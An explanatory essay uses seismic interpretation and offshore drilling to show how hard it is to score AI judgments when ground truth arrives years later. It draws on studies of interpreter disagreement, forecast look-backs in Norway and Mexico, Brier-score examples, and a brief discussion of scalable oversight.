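# Judging AI when the truth comes late and costs millions: lessons from seismic interpretation

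## What does a seismic interpreter judge, and when does the truth arrive?

Seismic interpreters read underground images that geophysicists make from reflected sound. Oil and gas companies use these interpretations to choose where to drill. The interpreter follows rock layers across the image, marks faults (breaks along which the layers have moved) and maps prospects (drillable places that may hold oil or gas). The rock usually lies kilometres down, often under the sea, so nobody can look at it without drilling a well.

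Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of this work. In *Exploration*, the Norwegian Offshore Directorate expects AI to speed up seismic interpretation and help find oil and gas that people have overlooked. Such claims are hard to check because the test is an exploration well, which a company drills to test a prospect. Offshore, a well costs tens of millions of dollars and comes years after the interpretation, and companies drill at only a few of the places interpreters have judged.

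### How echoes become an image

In a conventional marine survey, a ship fires air guns, which send pulses of sound through the water and into the rock. Wherever the rock changes, some of the sound bounces back, and hydrophones (underwater microphones) in long cables towed behind the ship record the echoes. Near platforms, where a ship towing these cables cannot manoeuvre, companies place the receivers on the seabed.

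The interpreter needs depths, but the recordings contain travel times. Suppose an echo returns after 2 seconds and sound travels through the rock at an average of 2,500 metres a second. The sound travelled down and back, so the reflecting surface is 2,500 metres deep. If the average speed is actually 2,600 metres a second, the surface is 100 metres deeper. Geophysicists estimate the speed from small differences in the arrival times at different hydrophones, and from nearby wells if there are any. They then use that speed to shift each echo back to the point it came from. If the error in the speed varies from place to place, the image can show a dome where the layers are flat, or flatten a real one.

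The strength of an echo depends on acoustic impedance, which is the density of a rock multiplied by the speed of sound in it. When sound passes straight down from a rock of impedance Z1 into a rock of impedance Z2, the fraction of its amplitude that returns is

R = (Z2 − Z1) / (Z2 + Z1).

Different rocks can return the same echo, as an invented but realistic example shows. A mudstone has a density of 2.4 grams per cubic centimetre and a sound speed of 2.75 kilometres a second, which gives an impedance of 6.6. Beneath it lies a gas-filled sandstone with a density of 2.0 and a speed of 2.7, so its impedance is 5.4. R is −1.2/12, or −0.1, so a tenth of the amplitude returns with its sign reversed. If the rock below were instead a softer mudstone with a density of 2.25 and a speed of 2.4, its impedance would also be 5.4 and the echo would be the same. Sound that strikes the boundary at a slant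 gives some extra information, because density and speed then affect the echo differently, and interpreters use it where the data are clean enough.

Seismic images also lose fine detail. A sound wave at 30 cycles a second, travelling at 3,000 metres a second, is 100 metres long. The echoes from the top and base of a layer begin to merge once the layer is thinner than about a quarter of that length, or 25 metres. A 10-metre sand and a 20-metre sand can therefore differ mainly in brightness, which other factors also affect. A fault that has shifted the layers by only a few metres may leave no visible step.

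Some rocks make imaging much harder. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate explains that basalt, a volcanic rock that covers parts of the western Norwegian Sea, reflects, scatters and absorbs the sound, so very little of it reaches the layers below and returns. Recording from several directions sharpens the picture in complex geology, and full-waveform inversion, which fits a model of the rock to the whole recorded signal rather than only to selected echoes, reduces the uncertainty further. But interpreters still have to fill in what remains unclear from their knowledge of how rocks form, and they do not all fill it in the same way.

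A direct hydrocarbon indicator (DHI) is a feature of the seismic image that may come from oil or gas in the rock. Gas lowers the impedance of a sandstone and can make its reflection unusually strong. A flat reflection that cuts across tilted layers may also be a DHI, because the boundary between gas and the water beneath it is level. Neither feature is proof of a gas field. A few per cent of gas in the pores slows sound almost as much as a full charge does, so an amount too small to be worth producing can look much like a field.

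### A fault and a prospect are different claims

A seismic interpreter who marks a fault is making a claim about the shape of the rock, and may make hundreds of such claims in one survey. Hardly any are ever tested directly, because a borehole is only a few tens of centimetres wide and may cross just one or two of the mapped faults. Drillers can recognise those faults by a missing or repeated stretch of rock. For nearly all of the map, an interpretation can only be compared with other interpretations.

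A well can test the claim "this prospect holds oil", but only if somebody pays to drill it. For the claim to be true, several conditions must all hold. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Analysing dry exploration wells* groups them under three headings: reservoir (porous rock of sufficient quality), source (rock that has generated oil or gas, and a route along which the oil or gas could migrate) and trap (a closed shape with a seal that keeps the oil or gas in). The chance of success is the probability, stated before drilling, that the prospect holds producible oil or gas. If a team gives reservoir, source and trap probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and treats them as independent, the chance of success is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28.

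Faults affect the trap part of this calculation, since a fault can seal a reservoir or let it leak. But the result of the well gives little evidence about the faults themselves. A company can find oil using a badly drawn map, or drill an accurately mapped structure and get a dry hole, a well with no producible oil or gas.

Mukluk is the famous case of a promising structure that yielded no oil. In 1983 Sohio, an American oil company, and its partners drilled this prospect in the Beaufort Sea off Alaska, hoping for a second Prudhoe Bay, the largest oil field in North America. The trap was enormous, but the drillers found the reservoir rock stained with oil and full of water. The usual explanation is that the trap had once held oil, which later escaped. Published estimates of the cost vary, but with the leases included they run well above a billion dollars, and drilling was the smaller part.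 The seismic image had shown the shape of the rock well enough, but it could not show whether the oil was still there.

### From licence to well

Slagugle, a prospect in the Norwegian Sea, went through the usual steps. ConocoPhillips took the licence in Norway's 2016 licensing round, according to Pandion Energy's *Appraisal well confirms Slagugle oil discovery* (2025). ConocoPhillips' *Relinquishment report PL 1001*, on another of its licences in the same sea, shows what a company does in the first years after an award. The partners received that licence in March 2019 and planned to spend two years buying and reprocessing 3D seismic data, studying how the rock and its fluids should affect the echoes, and revising the model of sound speeds. They would decide early in 2021 whether to drill or drop the licence, and they later gave it up.

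Before such a decision, the team needs both a probability and a success-case volume, which is the amount of oil or gas it expects if the prospect holds any. Pancontinental Energy, an Australian company, has published both numbers for Oryx, a prospect off Namibia. The Market Online, an investor-news site, reported that the company raised the geological chance of success from 22.5 to 26.2 per cent after further study of the seismic data, and put its own share of the volume at 815 million barrels in the middle case. Multiplying the two gives about 214 million barrels. That product helps a company rank prospects, but it does not predict what a well will find, because a well at Oryx would most probably find nothing and might find several times that amount.

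In July 2019 Pandion Energy agreed to take a fifth of the Slagugle licence. ConocoPhillips then expected to drill in 2020 or 2021, according to Offshore's *Pandion seeking entry to ConocoPhillips Norway license* (2019). It drilled in 2020 and that December announced an oil discovery of between 75 and 200 million barrels. The first real answer about the prospect came about four years after the licensing round.

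The best recent figures for the price of such an answer are also Norwegian. Westwood, an energy consultancy, counted 289 exploration wells off Norway between 2014 and 2023 and estimated that drilling them cost 12.1 billion dollars, or roughly 42 million dollars a well. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate puts all exploration costs from 2000 to 2025 at close to 800 billion kroner for a little over 1,000 wells, or nearly 800 million kroner a well. Norwegian Petroleum's *Exploration activity* notes that exploration costs in Norway also include seismic surveys, so this average is not directly comparable with Westwood's.

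Four years is not long in the oil industry. In October 2026 Equinor, Norway's state-controlled oil company, announced a discovery at Grimsnes, a prospect in the North Sea. The licence dates from 1993 (Oil and Gas Online, *Oil And Gas Discovery In The North Sea Adding Volumes To Oseberg*, 2026), though it also covers a field that has produced since 2002, so its owners were already using it before the discovery. Finding out how much oil a discovery really yields means waiting for production, and that wait has grown. Fields took an average of 4.9 years from discovery to start-up between 1960 and 1980, according to Global Energy Monitor (2026), a research organisation that tracks energy projects. Its report *Longer leads* (Zimmerman and Fralikhina, 2026) puts the average now at about fifteen years.

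### What a well leaves open

In seismic interpretation, wells provide the best available ground truth, meaning the facts eventually used to score a judgment, but each well samples only a narrow part of a large body of rock. After a discovery, companies drill appraisal wells to learn how far the oil extends. At Slagugle, the first appraisal well changed the assessment of the discovery.

ConocoPhillips drilled it in 2022, only 0.75 kilometres from the discovery well, as Offshore Energy's *ConocoPhillips curbs resource estimate for Norwegian oil discovery* reported. The well was dry, although the drillers went through 122 metres of sandstone with very good reservoir quality, and tests indicated that part of the reservoir connected the two wells. The interpreters had correctly predicted the sand but overestimated the oil. According to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Delineation of oil discovery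 6507/5-10 S (Slagugle) northeast of the Heidrun field* (2022), the estimate fell from 12–32 million standard cubic metres of oil equivalent to 6–13 million, so the two ranges barely overlap. Offshore Engineer's *ConocoPhillips Slashes Slagugle Discovery Size Estimate After Appraisal Well Dud* gives the new range as about 38 to 82 million barrels.

A second appraisal well in 2025 did find oil. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Appraisal well confirms oil discovery in the Norwegian Sea (6507/5-12 S)* (2025) gives 4.9 to 9.8 million cubic metres, but only for one group of layers. Other layers may add to that, so the estimate was not simply cut again. After three wells, the top of the range was still twice the bottom. Pandion Energy described the result as within the pre-drill estimates. It must mean the estimates from before the 2025 well, because the whole new range lies below the one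 from 2020. A forecaster who predicted 15 million cubic metres before the discovery would have looked accurate in 2021 and wrong in 2022.

Estimates can also grow. *Delineation of discovery in the Norwegian Sea (6507/4-4 S)* (Norwegian Offshore Directorate, 2024) reports that an appraisal well at Adriana, another discovery in the Norwegian Sea, led the operator to raise its estimate from 3–5 to 4–7 million cubic metres. The preliminary range for Grimsnes, 19 to 50 million barrels, could therefore move either way. For now it is so wide that two interpreters who had forecast 20 and 50 million barrels could both say the well had proved them right.

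A well's result also depends on where the company drills. Oil and gas are lighter than water and collect at the top of a structure, so companies commonly drill there. Schneider, Citron and colleagues (2023), in *Drilling an exploration prospect downdip*, point out that this tends to maximise the chance of a discovery but may prove too little volume to justify development. A well lower down the flank is less likely to find oil or gas, but if it does, the field is probably large enough to develop. The same small accumulation would therefore count as a success if the company drilled at the top and as a dry hole if it drilled on the flank.

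A dry hole can also mislead people about the ground next to it, and Johan Sverdrup is the standard example. This North Sea field, among Norway's largest, holds about 2.7 billion barrels. Lindberg writes in *Discovering Johan Sverdrup*, a history from the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that well 16/3-2 would have proved the field in 1976 if it had been drilled 600 metres further west. In Energy Voice's *Statoil's Johan Sverdrup the industry's 200metre miss*, Øivind Reinertsen, then a senior vice president at Statoil (now Equinor), says a well drilled in 1967 missed by 200 metres. The two accounts may concern different wells, but in both an early well was slightly too far east. The museum's account is firmer because it names the well and draws on official well records, while the 1967 story comes from an executive's remark at a conference.

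Companies drew the wrong conclusion from such results. By Lindberg's account, disappointing wells made drilling for oil of this age in the area look unwise for 32 years. Opinion shifted after Lundin, a Swedish company, found oil nearby, which showed that oil could migrate through the area. Lundin drilled the discovery well in 2010, but nobody yet knew the size of the find. Oilfield Technology's *Johan Sverdrup in the company of giants* reports that the companies had drilled 21 appraisal wells and eight sidetracks (branches from existing wells) by February 2015. Production began in the autumn of 2019.

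An AI could score well by one definition of drilling success and poorly by another. Norwegian Petroleum reports 229 discoveries from 468 wildcats, the first wells on new prospects, between 2010 and 2024, a success rate of about 50 per cent. Westwood counts only commercial discoveries and reports 28 per cent for 2014 to 2023. The periods differ somewhat, but most of the gap must come from discoveries that weren't worth developing.

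### How to score a forecast

Once the definition is settled and the wells are drilled, we can compare a forecaster's probabilities with the results. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a team is well calibrated, about three in ten of the prospects to which it gives a probability of 0.3 should succeed. Discrimination is how much the forecaster's probabilities differ between prospects that succeed and prospects that fail. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, reflects both. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better.

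Take five imaginary prospects, and compare a forecaster who tells them apart with one who answers 0.6 every time.

| Forecast | Outcome | Squared error | Squared error of a constant 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Mean (Brier score) | | 0.138 | 0.24 |

Three of the five wells succeed, so the constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for choosing where to drill because it gives every prospect the same number. The varied forecasts score better because they average 0.6 for the successes and 0.25 for the failures. Their calibration looks worse, with an overall average of 0.46 against a success rate of 0.6. With only five wells, that gap means almost nothing, because the forecasts imply 2.3 successes, give or take about one, and there were three.

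The score is just as sensitive to a single well. Had the prospect at 0.8 come in dry, the first forecaster's Brier score would have risen from 0.138 to 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 0.5 every time. At Westwood's average cost per well, the five wells would have come to about 210 million dollars. Small improvements are even harder to detect. Drilling Oryx would not show whether the old forecast of 22.5 per cent or the revised 26.2 was the better judgment, because the old one would score better if the well was dry and the revised one would score better if there was oil.

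AI researchers face a broader version of this difficulty. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the answer themselves. Many proposals give the human judge help, such as a second AI that looks for errors in the first one's work, in the hope that a weaker judge can then supervise a stronger system.

A manager who has to approve a well is in much the same position. Neither the manager nor the experts advising the manager can see the rock. If an AI marks a prospect that all of them had rejected, it may have found something they missed or it may be wrong, and their opinion cannot settle which. The setting is useful for studying oversight because drilling later gives an answer for some prospects that does not depend on what anyone believed. However, companies drill prospects that look promising, not a random sample.

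Some tests of AI in geology are faster. The industry consortium Force published an open set of 1,100 questions and answers about the Norwegian shelf so that companies could measure the quality of AI models, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate. Anyone can score a model on it in an afternoon because the answers come from existing reports and data, whereas the answer for an undrilled prospect isn't known yet.

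## How far do expert interpreters disagree?

When two interpreters disagree about an undrilled prospect, nobody yet knows which is right. Bond, Gibbs and colleagues (2007), in *What do you think this is?*, avoided this problem by generating a synthetic seismic image from a computer model, so they knew the right answer. In the model, they stretched flat layers so that a fault grew, then squeezed them so that the same fault moved back the other way, a sequence geologists call inversion.

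They printed the image in colour on an A4 sheet with a questionnaire on the back, and handed it out in 2005 and 2006 at conferences, workshops and universities in Europe, North America and the Middle East. They collected 412 interpretations. About half the people in Bond's studies came from industry and half from academia, according to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. Participants ranged from undergraduates to professionals with more than 15 years' experience, so only some were experts.

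The researchers sorted the answers by tectonic setting, the kind of movement that deformed the rock. Stretching produces normal faults, where the upper block slides down, and squeezing produces thrust or reverse faults, where it moves up. To limit their bias, they accepted only explicit evidence of a setting, such as arrows, written notes or layers drawn out of line across a fault.

| Setting | Share of the 412 answers |
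|---|---|
| Thrusting | 26% |
| Inversion (the correct answer) | 21% |
| Rising salt or mud | 8% |
| Stretching | 6% |
| Sideways movement | 2% |
| Other | 5% |
| Unclear | 32% |

The figure of 21 per cent uses a loose definition of a right answer, because it includes people who put the stretching on one fault and the squeezing on another. Only 10 per cent drew inversion on a single fault, as in the model. But the figure also counts drawings the researchers could not classify as if they were wrong. Without those drawings, 31 per cent of the answers were right and 38 per cent showed thrusting.

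Interpreters with more than 15 years' experience were wrong as often as students, with 76 per cent of each group giving a wrong answer. Specialists leaned slightly towards their own subject. Ten per cent of the experts in stretched rock saw stretching, compared with 3 per cent of everyone else, though not all such differences were statistically significant. At a petroleum conference, two interpreters with more than 15 years' experience marked the same features near the top of the image as faults, although the model had no faults there. The specialist in thrusts called them thrusts, and the specialist in stretching called them normal faults.

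Participants who used more techniques to examine the image did better. Of the 31 who used three, such as tracing faults, following layers and sketching how the structure had developed, 52 per cent were right, compared with 13 per cent of those who used only one. Bond and colleagues take this as a sign of closer scrutiny, but better interpreters may simply use more techniques.

### Was the test fair?

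Bond and colleagues built a model whose image would allow several realistic interpretations, so a wrong answer could still be a reasonable one. The participants had a single vertical slice, with no wells and no location, and many asked where it came from. A company's interpreter would normally know the region and could test a first idea, for instance by undoing the fault movements on a computer to see whether the layers fit back together. Using a single slice also made sideways fault movement nearly impossible to recognise, because that movement goes into or out of the page.

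The experiment measures how many different explanations trained people will give for one image when they have no other information, so we can't use it to estimate how often interpreters in oil companies are wrong.

More context would probably have helped, but it can also mislead. Bond and colleagues point out that an interpreter who knows a section comes from the Gulf of Mexico will expect salt and may stop considering anything else. *Uncertainties in joint analysis of geological and multi-source geophysical data* (Rohmer, Allanic and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller exercise at the French Geological Survey, in which participants had much more information. The exercise also started from a model with a known answer, adapted from a real search for helium. Three teams, each with a geologist and a geophysicist, had six hours to work with a geological map, borehole data, and gravity and electrical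 measurements. They received the seismic images halfway through.

The teams identified large structures well enough to plan further surveys, but they also tended to interpret noise as geology. They treated the seismic image as perfect data and played down its clear conflict with the borehole, even though they should have seen from flaws in the image that the conversion from travel time to depth was wrong. Three teams are too few to give an error rate, but their members were mid-career and senior, and they still trusted the wrong source despite having a borehole to check against.

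### Seeing the same thing and explaining it differently

Interpreters can disagree because they notice different features, apply different geological concepts to the same features, or draw the same fault in different places. These causes often occur together but need different remedies.

In the 2007 experiment, 69 per cent of participants noticed one segment of the main faults and 68 per cent noticed another, but only 23 per cent marked all three main fault strands. Sixty-two per cent marked a patch with hardly any signal, and many of them labelled it as gas or as rising salt or mud. In the model, it was a small branch of a fault. In a real project, a gas label would count as a direct hydrocarbon indicator and could influence a decision to drill.

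What interpreters mark also depends on their purpose. *CRACKS* (2024), which describes a set of fault labels for training AI, notes that geophysicists who monitor earthquakes want only active faults, while those who plan carbon storage want only faults that seal.

Differences of concept are harder to settle, even among experts. In *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*, Macrae, Bond and colleagues (2016) asked five leading experts, with a median of 24.5 years' experience since their highest degree, to separately interpret a real section from the North Sea. They produced five different interpretations, and the researchers judged that all five fitted the data and obeyed the accepted rules of geology. Four of the five experts thought the rock had been stretched. All five drew salt, but only four considered it a key feature.

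Macrae and colleagues then gave the section to 444 other geoscientists and scored each by how many of the six to nine key features they had found from the interpretation of the expert they matched best. The median was three. Specialists in structural geology, the study of how rocks deform, had 3.25 times the odds of a higher score compared with people who had a basic working knowledge of it. The 2007 finding that long experience did not help concerned years in the field, not knowledge of structural geology, so the two results need not conflict. Unlike the 2007 study, this one had no known truth to score against, so Macrae and colleagues could measure only resemblance to an expert, and specialists may resemble the experts partly because they learned the same things.

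An experiment with 161 students shows how an early choice can determine the rest of an interpretation. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (*Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data*, 2019) gave them part of a seismic section from off north-western Australia and asked them to interpret the main faults and one rock layer. Of the 119 interpretations with a clear direction, 67 had faults sloping down to the right and 52 had them sloping down to the left, as in the published interpretation.

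Students who took the strong right-sloping reflections for rock layers went on to draw left-sloping normal faults through the gaps between them. Others took the same reflections for faults, and then often had to draw their rock layer straight across other reflections. The researchers found no sign that students reconsidered when the data stopped fitting their first idea. The researchers had also stretched the picture vertically by different amounts for different students, but that mattered much less than the first idea.

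Professionals split similarly over a 200-kilometre section across the edge of the continent off eastern India. In May 2016, 17 small groups interpreted it at a conference in Aviemore, Scotland. The organisers did not tell them the location, and no group remembered seeing the section before. Geologists have two main ideas about such places. Continental crust may meet oceanic crust at a sharp boundary, or it may pass into it through a transition zone. Eleven groups drew a transition zone, five drew a sharp boundary, and one drew something that fitted neither category.

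Nearly all the groups drew the top and the base of the crust in similar places near the two ends of the section, whichever idea they preferred. In the middle, where the crust is thinnest, their estimates of its thickness differed by up to 10 kilometres. The sharp boundaries they drew lay anywhere from 75 to 142 kilometres along the section. Individual interpreters may have disagreed more than this, because each group of three to five people had to settle on one drawing.

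### How far apart do they draw the same fault?

Even interpreters who agree that a fault exists may place it hundreds of metres apart. In *Impact of seismic image quality on fault interpretation uncertainty*, Alcalde, Bond and colleagues (2017) asked 196 people, from students to specialists with more than 30 years' experience, to draw the major fault on a 31-kilometre seismic section from the Gulf of Suez. Seventy saw the section with travel time on the vertical axis, and 126 saw it converted to depth, which stretched the image and reduced its contrast to about a third.

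On the time version, the middle half of the lines lay within a band 523 metres wide at a depth of about 4.5 kilometres and 1,234 metres wide at the bottom of the section. At the bottom of the low-contrast version, the band was about twice as wide. The most extreme lines at the bottom were some 15 kilometres apart on both versions. For comparison, the 1976 well that might have proved the Johan Sverdrup field missed it by 600 metres.

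The depth version was also 18 per cent taller, which may have changed how people saw the slope of the fault. But in both versions, the lines generally spread out most where contrast was low and the reflections were broken up. The choice of display, which has nothing to do with the rock, therefore affected where people put the fault.

Interpretations vary even with three-dimensional data. Schaaf and Bond (2019), in *Quantification of uncertainty in 3-D seismic interpretation*, compared 78 final-year students' interpretations of Gullfaks, a North Sea oil field. The students had a full seismic volume and 14 wells. Their positions for three major faults had average standard deviations of 791, 384 and 575 metres, and the spread grew with depth. For one fault, the standard deviation was almost four times as large where the data were noisy as where they were clear. This was the students' first practical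 course in 3D interpretation, and Schaaf and Bond expect professionals' interpretations to vary less, though it is unclear how much less. *Influences of workflow choices on 3D seismic interpretation*, a conference abstract, describes two interpreters of similar experience who worked on the same volume and differed notably over fault positions, but it gives no distances.

Part of the Gullfaks scatter arose because some students picked a neighbouring fault at the northern end of one fault, which split the students' lines there into two clusters. The students also connected the faults in 11 different ways, and the published expert interpretation matched either the second or the fourth most common. These differences matter to an oil company because how the faults connect determines which blocks of the reservoir are cut off from each other.

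### What averaging can repair

Averaging works best on the position of a line. If interpreters agree on which fault they are drawing and their errors are independent, some will place it too far east and others too far west, so their errors will partly cancel. Averaging 16 interpretations reduces the random part of the error to a quarter of a single interpreter's. Schaaf and Bond found some support for this at Gullfaks, where the students' median estimates of how far the layers had moved along the faults broadly matched the pattern in the published maps.

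A vote can help when people notice different things. Each of the two fault segments in the 2007 image would have passed a majority vote, although about three in ten participants missed each one. The patch with hardly any signal would also have passed. Voting recovers features that some people overlook by chance, but it also keeps those that most people pick out for the same bad reason.

Interpretations based on different concepts cannot be meaningfully averaged. The midpoint between a fault sloping left and a fault sloping right is a vertical fault, which fits neither group's idea of the rock. In the Indian experiment, the average position of the sharp boundary fell near the middle of the average transition zone, at roughly 100 kilometres. The two averages may have coincided only because both groups were looking at the same stretch of thin crust, so the match does not show that 100 kilometres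 is the right answer. When interpreters hold different concepts, a company learns more by keeping the alternatives separate and asking what evidence would distinguish them.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Suppose that several interpreters are placing a fault, and all of them use the same wrong speed of sound, which puts it 300 metres too far east. Each also makes an independent drawing error with a standard deviation of 400 metres. If b is the shared error, s the individual scatter and n the number of interpreters, the typical (root-mean-square) error of their average is

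E = √(b² + s²/n).

One interpreter has a typical error of √(300² + 400²), or 500 metres. For the average of 16 interpreters it is √(300² + 100²), about 316 metres, and for the average of 100 it is still 303. Yet the group looks more certain as it grows. From their own scatter, the 16 would calculate that their average was accurate to about 100 metres, when its typical error is about three times that. If they had all drawn the fault in the same wrong place, they would have calculated an uncertainty of zero.

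Training can produce a shared error too. In *Developing Competence in Fault Seismic Interpretation* (2025), Robledo Carvajal, Butler and Bond describe how Robledo Carvajal learned to interpret faults during a PhD. Robledo Carvajal first drew faults as the simple flat surfaces common in the literature, and saw that real ones were more complicated only after returning to fieldwork. This is one person's account, but anyone who learns from the same literature could start with the same habit. At Gullfaks, the students also drew faults with familiar shapes in noisy areas. If the real fault bends where the image is poor, a whole class can miss the bend.

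Wide disagreement is therefore better evidence about interpreters' errors than close agreement. If their lines lie a kilometre apart, some must be wrong by hundreds of metres, whereas interpreters whose lines nearly coincide may all be right or may all have made the same mistake.

In the 2007 experiment, about 107 participants chose thrusting and about 87 chose inversion, the correct answer. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a vote would still have picked the wrong answer. If two AI systems had read the same image, and one had answered "inversion" and the other "thrusting", a company that scored them by agreement with the participants would have preferred the one that was wrong.

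## How accurate are oil companies' forecasts once the wells are drilled?

Companies that explore off Norway must tell the Norwegian Offshore Directorate (the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate until 2024) what they expected from each wildcat well and what they found. The regulator uses these reports for look-backs, which compare forecasts made before drilling with the results. Companies tend to make more discoveries than they forecast, but smaller ones. Anyone who says that an AI judges prospects better than experts do has to compare it with this record.

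### Norway's look-backs

The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate based its first look-back on licence applications, in which companies estimate the volumes and probabilities of the prospects they have mapped. The study covered seven licensing rounds awarded between 1984 and 1994, according to Kalheim, who presented the data. Companies overestimated volumes by an average factor of 2.2, according to the directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses*. Only two in ten discoveries fell within the range the company had given.

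A company that wants a licence may exaggerate what it expects to find. In 1997 the directorate therefore started a project with the industry to compare the companies' pre-drilling estimates with the results. From 1998, operators (the companies that run the licences) had to report both.

| Forecasts compared | Average overestimate of volume |
|---|---|
| Licence applications, 8th to 14th rounds | 2.2 times |
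| 195 wildcats, 1990–1997 | 2.5 times |
| Wildcats, 1998–2007 | 2.5 times |
| Oil discoveries, 2007–2016 | 1.4 times |
| Gas discoveries, 2007–2016 | 2.1 times |

The pre-drilling estimates were no more accurate than those in the licence applications, so exaggeration to win licences can't be the main cause of the errors, unless the companies came to believe their own exaggerations. Better images did not obviously help either. Most of the 1998–2007 forecasts used three-dimensional seismic data, but their average error was the same as that of earlier forecasts.

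Operators also report a low estimate, which they think the volume has a 90 per cent chance of exceeding, and a high estimate, which they think it has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding. Eight discoveries in ten should fall between the two, but far fewer did in 2007–2016.

| | Below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good calibration | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Oil discoveries | 36% | 58% | 6% |
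| Gas discoveries | 37% | 47% | 16% |

The oil ranges were mainly too high. Only 6 per cent of discoveries landed above them, whereas about as many would have landed above as below if the ranges had simply been too narrow. The gas ranges were both too high and too narrow, because too many discoveries fell above and below them.

The directorate warns against directly comparing the two figures for oil, so the drop from 2.5 to 1.4 may not mean that forecasts improved. Its earlier studies compared totals for each well, while the latest compared each drilling target separately and left out finds that nobody had forecast.

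Later publications from the Norwegian Offshore Directorate make the same criticism but give no new factor. Veding's *A review of exploration activity and results 2015-2017 on the NCS* calls the volume forecasts for those years "very optimistic". In *Decisions under uncertainty*, Stordal (2024) told an industry meeting that companies still overestimate volumes and set their ranges too narrow, adding, "We do not seem to learn". The exploration chapter of the directorate's September 2026 resource report has no new comparison of forecasts with results.

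Forecasts for wells that companies had not yet drilled also looked high. GEO ExPro, a magazine for geologists, found that companies expected an average of 154 million barrels at 19 Norwegian licences with planned wells, or 114 million excluding the Barents Sea. The 50 commercial discoveries since 2015 had averaged 31 million. The comparison is rough because these were different prospects, and it presumably understates the gap because the historical average leaves out discoveries too small to develop.

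The results in a look-back are also estimates. Operators report them within six months of drilling, and appraisal wells can later change them, as happened at Slagugle. The first estimate for Carmen, a 2023 gas discovery in the North Sea, was 120 to 230 million barrels. After an appraisal well, the range fell to 21 to 107 million, according to OE Digital's *DNO Trims Estimates for Giant North Sea Gas-Condensate Discovery* (2026).

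### Eighty wells in Mexico

Mexico's regulator discussed companies' forecasts in recorded sessions before drilling and posted the recordings on YouTube. Alexei Milkov first used the recordings to score the forecasts for 61 wells in *Critical Comparison of Pre-drill Assessments and Drilling Outcomes*, and the full study in 2022 covered 80 wells by 21 companies. The companies gave these 80 wells an average chance of success of 35 per cent, which implies 28 discoveries, but they made 46.

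If the forecasts were right and the wells were independent, the probability of a result that good was about 0.0015 per cent. Results from wells in the same basin are somewhat correlated, so the true probability was higher, but chance is still a poor explanation. The companies were too pessimistic at every level of risk. The study reports the gap between forecast and success rate for each group, and the number of discoveries can be calculated from those gaps and the total.

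| Forecast chance of success | Wells | Average forecast | Discoveries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 8 | 17% | 4 | 50% |
| 21–40% | 52 | 30% | 27 | 52% |
| 41–60% | 18 | 53% | 13 | 72% |
| 61–80% | 2 | 71% | 2 | 100% |

The forecasts were badly calibrated but informative. Of the 34 prospects that companies gave more than a 35 per cent chance of success, 74 per cent succeeded, compared with 46 per cent of the 46 prospects below that level. But the forecasts were only modestly higher for successful wells, averaging 38 per cent for wells that found something and 30 per cent for dry holes.

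These averages give a Brier score of about 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for every well. Adding 23 percentage points to every forecast would improve the score to about 0.23, and that correction requires knowing the outcomes but no geology. Forecasting the overall success rate for every well would have scored 0.24. An AI could therefore beat these companies comfortably just by being less pessimistic, without seeing anything in the rock that their interpreters had missed. A fairer test would first correct the companies' forecasts for past pessimism.

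The volume forecasts were close in total, but this depended on a few large discoveries. For the 71 wells with known volumes, multiplying each well's chance of success by its success-case volume and adding the results gives 3,325 million barrels. The wells found 2,966 million, 11 per cent less. After the first 53 wells, the companies had found only half of what they expected, and four large discoveries among the last 18 made up most of the shortfall.

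Pemex, the Mexican state company, found 2.4 times the total it expected, while the international companies found a third of what they expected. Of the 37 discoveries with known volumes, 21 were more than twice or less than half the forecast size. At Sayulita, the Italian company Eni expected 650 million barrels and found 175 million. At Kuun, Pemex found about 12 times what it had expected. A forecast total can be accurate because large errors cancel, but a company choosing its next well needs accurate forecasts for individual wells.

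### Does ExxonMobil do better?

ExxonMobil reports a much better record. In *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, Rudolph and Goulding compared the company's forecasts with the results of its wildcat wells from 1994 to 2015. They judged the forecasts of both chance of success and volume to be unbiased across all the wells. The forecasts also separated high-risk prospects from low-risk ones and large from small. *Managing Uncertainties for Exploration Success* reports that the study covered around 550 wells, of which about half found oil or gas and 35 per cent were economic successes. Both rates were close to the forecasts.

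Individual volumes remained hard to predict even at ExxonMobil. The median error for its successful wildcats was 40 per cent, according to the American Association of Petroleum Geologists (AAPG).

ExxonMobil's forecasts were good on average, but they were biased for some types of prospect. Rudolph and Goulding found that prospects with a direct hydrocarbon indicator succeeded about twice as often as the others, and that the company had been too pessimistic about them. If its forecasts were right on average, it must have been somewhat too optimistic about the rest. An AI could improve on these forecasts just by learning to trust the indicators more. That would be useful, but it wouldn't require the AI to interpret the images better.

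Milkov argues that recent company accounts make the companies' forecasts look better than they were, because independent studies keep finding poor forecasts while the companies praise their own. Rudolph had retired from ExxonMobil, and Goulding still worked there. Companies also choose whether to publish, and one with an embarrassing record has little reason to. However, Chevron and BP have both published evidence of their own overestimates.

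The independent data also have weaknesses. In Norway, operators file the forecast and the result together after drilling, so they could adjust the forecast to fit the result. If any do, the real record is worse than the published one. In Mexico, the forecasts were public before drilling and the study covers some 90 to 95 per cent of the wells, which makes selective reporting much harder. But the regulator gave a single volume for each prospect rather than a range, and did not define success.

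Outsiders cannot check ExxonMobil's forecasts well by well. Still, ExxonMobil may forecast better than the average company, since it had hundreds of wells and one set of rules for assessing them. Milkov's results for 21 other companies do not rule that out.

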